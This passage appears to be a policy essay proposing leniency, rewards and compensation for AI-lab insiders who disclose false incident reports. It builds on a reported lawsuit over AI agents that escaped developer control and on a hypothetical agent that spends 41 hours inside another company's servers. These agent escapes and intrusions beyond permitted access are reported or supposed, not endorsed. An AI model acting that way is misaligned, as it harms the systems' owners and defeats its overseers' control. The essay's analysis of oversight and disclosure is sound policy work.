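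A dishonest account of an incident is a more realistic danger to an employee than the incident itself. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Part of the case concerns what the company disclosed. Bonta alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told his investigators of more than 80 (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). The larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. He also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied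 that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

The case is civil, and no court has ruled on the allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the defendants as two OpenAI entities and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may name later. In the reported claims, the state doesn't accuse any individual employee of a crime. But when a regulator asks about an incident, employees write the reports and choose which logs to hand over. Anyone who did that dishonestly would have reason to fear prosecution, even if the incident itself was an accident.

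### Ruth's incident report

Suppose Ruth, an engineer at a frontier developer in California, helps write such a report. An agent under test has spent 41 hours inside another company's servers. Ruth has read the logs, but her director tells her to write that the agent got out for a few minutes and opened no customer files. She does, and the company sends the report to California's Office of Emergency Services and to a federal agency that collects such reports. The company still runs the same test every night through the same faulty connection.

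| Stage | What an authority could promise Ruth in December 2026 | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before contact | Protection for her job; SDNY's published terms, which cover false statements | SDNY may have no jurisdiction, and she can't check whether someone else has already reported |
| After an anonymous hypothetical question | An informal view of how the office treats such cases | The reply binds nobody, and the question points to a handful of companies |
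| After disclosure | Limits on the use of her words, then perhaps a non-prosecution agreement | Until the office signs the agreement, it can follow leads from her account; afterwards, other offices can still charge her |
| At trial | The same agreement, or a court order against using her testimony | The company whose servers the agent entered can sue her, and future employers will know her name |

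While Ruth delays, the tests continue, which creates a risk that wouldn't exist if she were disclosing a false report about a finished test. Suppose that each nightly test has a 1% chance of letting an agent out again. If Ruth's lawyer negotiates for six weeks before she discloses anything, the company runs the test 42 more times, and the chance of at least one more escape is about 34%. Delay also worsens Ruth's own position, because if she helps to run the test after reading those logs, she can no longer say she didn't know that the connection was faulty.

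### Existing proposals

Beri and Baker propose a central whistleblower office for the AI industry. It would investigate tips, pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty, and let them report anonymously through a lawyer or a website. It would also advise people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation. For foreign staff, Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which the United States gives to informants who help law enforcement. They think a similar programme could expose the smuggling of AI chips and breaches of international agreements.

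In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat whistleblower programmes as one of six largely independent ways to check that a country is keeping its promises about AI. They consider these programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but think they may not work, because success depends heavily on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, come closest to proposing immunity. They would protect people from criminal or civil liability "with respect to protected disclosures". That seems to cover Ruth for handing over the logs, but not for writing the false report. They also want criminal penalties for managers who retaliate.

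Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would protect whistleblowers and require the largest developers to report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). As a side effect, more employees would help write reports for a federal agency and could face a federal charge if they lied.

None of these proposals includes leniency for the reporter's own offence. The terms below are inferences from the antitrust and aviation schemes and from the economic models, and no authority has adopted them for AI.

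### Which conduct should qualify

Ruth has to be able to tell from the offer whether it covers what she did. It could cover false statements about AI tests and incidents, failures to report them, and altered records, if the insider comes forward before an authority starts asking about the incident. It would exclude anyone who deliberately used a model to attack someone.

Regulators depend on honest incident reports, and they may worry that staff will file misleading ones and plan to confess later if they need to. That would be risky, because an insider loses the automatic offer if an investigation begins first, and the company would still face its own penalty. Some staff may take the risk anyway, which is a reason to make the offer available to each person only once.

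The nightly tests are harder to cover because they may be legal, and leniency can't forgive a lawful act. Ruth could instead receive a letter stating that the authority sees no offence in the facts she described, as the Antitrust Division already does for applicants who turn out to have committed no crime. If officials object to giving free legal advice to every worried engineer, they could limit the letters to reports of a substantial and specific danger, the standard in the federal whistleblower bill. The letter wouldn't bind her employer, so she would still need protection from retaliation.

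Stricter regulation would also turn some dangerous but lawful practices into violations. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring developers to get a regulator's authorisation before training the largest models and its approval before deploying them. An insider who knew that the company had deployed such a model internally without approval could then report a breach, and one who had helped deploy it could need leniency.

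### First reporters and ringleaders

Suppose two other engineers worked on the report, and Ruth thinks there is an even chance that one of them has already confessed. She faces a sanction of 100 if convicted and a personal loss of 4 if she reports. If she stays silent, her chance of being convicted is 90% if a colleague has confessed and 10% otherwise.

| Ruth's choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
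| Stay silent | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50 |
| Report, when only the first reporter gets leniency | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 + 4 = 54 |
| Report, when the second reporter pays 40 | 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 + 4 = 24 |

If only the first reporter gets leniency, Ruth stays silent because she may already be too late. A declining scale gives her a reason to report even if she is second. It also weakens the incentive to report first, since the second reporter still gets some leniency, but she would still much rather pay nothing than 40. The authority may need the second witness anyway, because one engineer may know how the team wrote the report and another how the connection failed. A marker would also help Ruth, because she could find out whether she is first before giving any details.

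A ringleader exclusion would bar the director who gave the order from leniency. But he may be the only person who knows whether executives above him approved it, and without hope of leniency he has a strong reason to delete the logs. He could still ask for a tailored promise in return for evidence against those executives. Everyone else should be able to check easily in advance whether the exclusion applies to them. SDNY excludes some people, such as the finance chief, because of their position, which is a much clearer test than asking who "originated" a false sentence. An AI offer could exclude whoever had final approval of the report and anyone who ordered or threatened others. Ruth drafted the sentence on instructions, so she would qualify for leniency.

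### Automatic or discretionary leniency

If Ruth meets the published conditions, the offer should guarantee her leniency, and the authority should have to prove any breach. A prosecutor would dislike this guarantee because it could protect someone who helped to hide a death. For example, the agent might have disabled a hospital's computers during those 41 hours, and a patient might have died as a result.

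The authority can deal with part of this problem by writing exclusions before anyone comes forward. It might deny automatic leniency to a person who knew, when writing the report, that the incident had seriously injured someone. If Ruth didn't know about the hospital, she would keep her protection, and the victim's family might reasonably find that unjust. But if prosecutors could instead withdraw the promise when the consequences turned out to be bad, Ruth couldn't rely on the offer, because she can't know those consequences in advance.

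### Which authorities have to agree

Federal prosecutors, California's attorney general and a county district attorney might all investigate Ruth, and the other company's servers may be in a different state. On 17 September, the New York attorney general asked AI workers to report "dangerous" as well as potentially unlawful conduct (Gurrieri, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*, 2026). Her office has indicated that it may bring civil claims under the federal hacking statute, according to Mondaq. On 17 November, she announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, including the RAISE Act (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

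The leaders of enforcement offices also change. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that a few states have filed or are considering cases over intrusions by AI agents, and that thirteen new state attorneys general take office in January 2027. A promise to Ruth should therefore bind the office even after its leader changes.

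Congress could bind state and federal prosecutors by statute. In *Ullmann v. United States* (1956), the Supreme Court upheld a law that protected witnesses in national security inquiries from both state and federal prosecution. Congress could attach a similar clause to a larger bill. In June 2026, Senators Grassley and Chris Coons introduced whistleblower protections for AI staff as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

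States could fairly object if Congress forgave violations of their laws, particularly since several regulated frontier developers before Congress did. A voluntary version would avoid this objection. Each authority could sign the same published terms, and a public list would show which had joined. Ruth's lawyer could then see which authorities might still prosecute her, though she would have no protection from any that refused to sign.

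### A neutral recipient and the company's secrets

Like pilots, Ruth could report first to an office with no power to punish. The office would give her lawyer a dated receipt, warn the regulator about the faulty connection the same day, and withhold her name until prosecutors decided, under the published terms, whether to grant her leniency.

The aviation system forwards reports of crimes to prosecutors with the reporter's name attached. That rule is reasonable, since a public office that conceals offenders may lose the public's trust. But the new office would conceal only the name, for a short time. Congress or a state legislature would also have to protect its files from subpoenas. Without that protection, Ruth should leave her name with her own lawyer. AIWI already runs Third Opinion, which lets insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information, as Ganz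 and Koch describe. It could help Ruth judge how dangerous the tests are, but it can't protect her from prosecution.

An engineer caught copying a model's weights could claim to have been collecting evidence, so the offer should not cover copying weights or working attack methods. Ruth doesn't need either, because the case depends on the logs and her director's instructions. She can describe the logs, and officials can then demand them or examine them on the company's premises.

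The recipient must also be able to keep disclosures secure. LawAI recommends a designated office or hotline, and suggests that companies would worry less about their trade secrets if it were the only protected channel. LawAI considered the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security a natural choice if the bureau kept its role in collecting reports from frontier developers. With a single channel, Ruth would have no other protected way to report if the office ignored her, so the law could let her approach a second authority after a fixed time. Ganz and Koch add that any agency receiving these reports needs enough technical expertise to evaluate them.

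### A duty to stop the tests

Antitrust leniency requires applicants to stop taking part in the cartel. Ruth can't cancel her employer's tests, and if she suddenly refuses to run them, her director may guess that she has talked to someone. Investigators may also want her to carry on as normal while they gather evidence.

The duty should therefore cover only what Ruth controls. She would have to disclose the continuing danger immediately, before any bargaining over her own case, and take no further part in the tests unless the authority told her in writing to continue. The agreement should state the date this duty begins, since the lack of one caused much of the trouble in the Stolt-Nielsen case. Ruth would give up her most urgent information before she had a signed promise, so the published terms would have to bar prosecutors from using it, or leads from it, against her.

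Her warning is less useful to an authority that can't stop the tests. Baker Botts explains that under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the model threatened, in the near future, harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. A faulty connection might not qualify. The regulator could still ask the company to fix the connection, which would probably work in many cases, but the request might reveal that somebody had reported the problem.

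### Replacing lost equity

Even full leniency wouldn't replace Ruth's income. The largest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If California paid informants 10 to 30% of the penalty, as Beri and Baker suggest for an AI scheme, Ruth would receive $100,000 to $300,000 for a violation fined at the maximum. Kokotajlo expected to lose nearly $2 million in equity, so the reward would cover 5 to 15% of a loss like his. If the case had an even chance of success, the expected payment would fall to $50,000 to $150,000.

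To match $2 million, a 30% reward would require a penalty of about $6.7 million, and a 10% reward would require $20 million. Bonta's lawsuit, which seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, could lead to a much smaller penalty. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, and a 30% reward would be $120,000. The total might be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled.

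A fixed reward doesn't depend on a penalty, so the regulator could also pay it for reports of dangers that break no law. It might offer $500,000 for a report that leads it to order a repair. A single amount would overpay for some minor faults and underpay for grave ones, although the regulator could set two or three amounts based on severity. The reward would have to be far above the $10,000 to $30,000 that the Justice Department announced for health care fraud tips, which is at most 1.5% of $2 million.

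A compensation fund would address the loss more directly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* argues that insiders who speak up need a way to recover their losses. Developers could pay a levy into the fund, which would replace an insider's lost salary and equity while a claim against the employer continued. If the fund made five payments of $2 million a year, five companies splitting the $10 million total equally would each pay $2 million, or 0.4% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million.

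The fund might attract people who were about to lose their jobs anyway, so it could require evidence that the report contributed to the loss. This would exclude some honest people who couldn't prove why they were dismissed. Shares in a private company are hard to value, so the fund could use the price from the company's latest share sale. It could pay monthly and recover the money from any employer that lost in court.

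Lawmakers could also raise the penalties for hiding an incident, for example by applying the revenue-based fines that Gitau and colleagues proposed for retaliation. An informant's share of a $50 million fine could then be $5 million to $15 million. Employees who own shares might resent a colleague whose report led to such a fine, though at a company worth $100 billion the fine itself would reduce a $2 million holding by only about $1,000. Bad publicity could cost them far more, but it would follow a serious incident whatever the fine.

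A $15 million reward might tempt an insider to let a violation grow before reporting it. Paying it to Ruth, who helped create the violation, would be hard to defend. She could instead be compensated for her losses, minus any bonus she earned for the false report, so that nobody profits from writing a false report in order to confess to it. Sam, who had no part in hiding anything, could receive the full reward.
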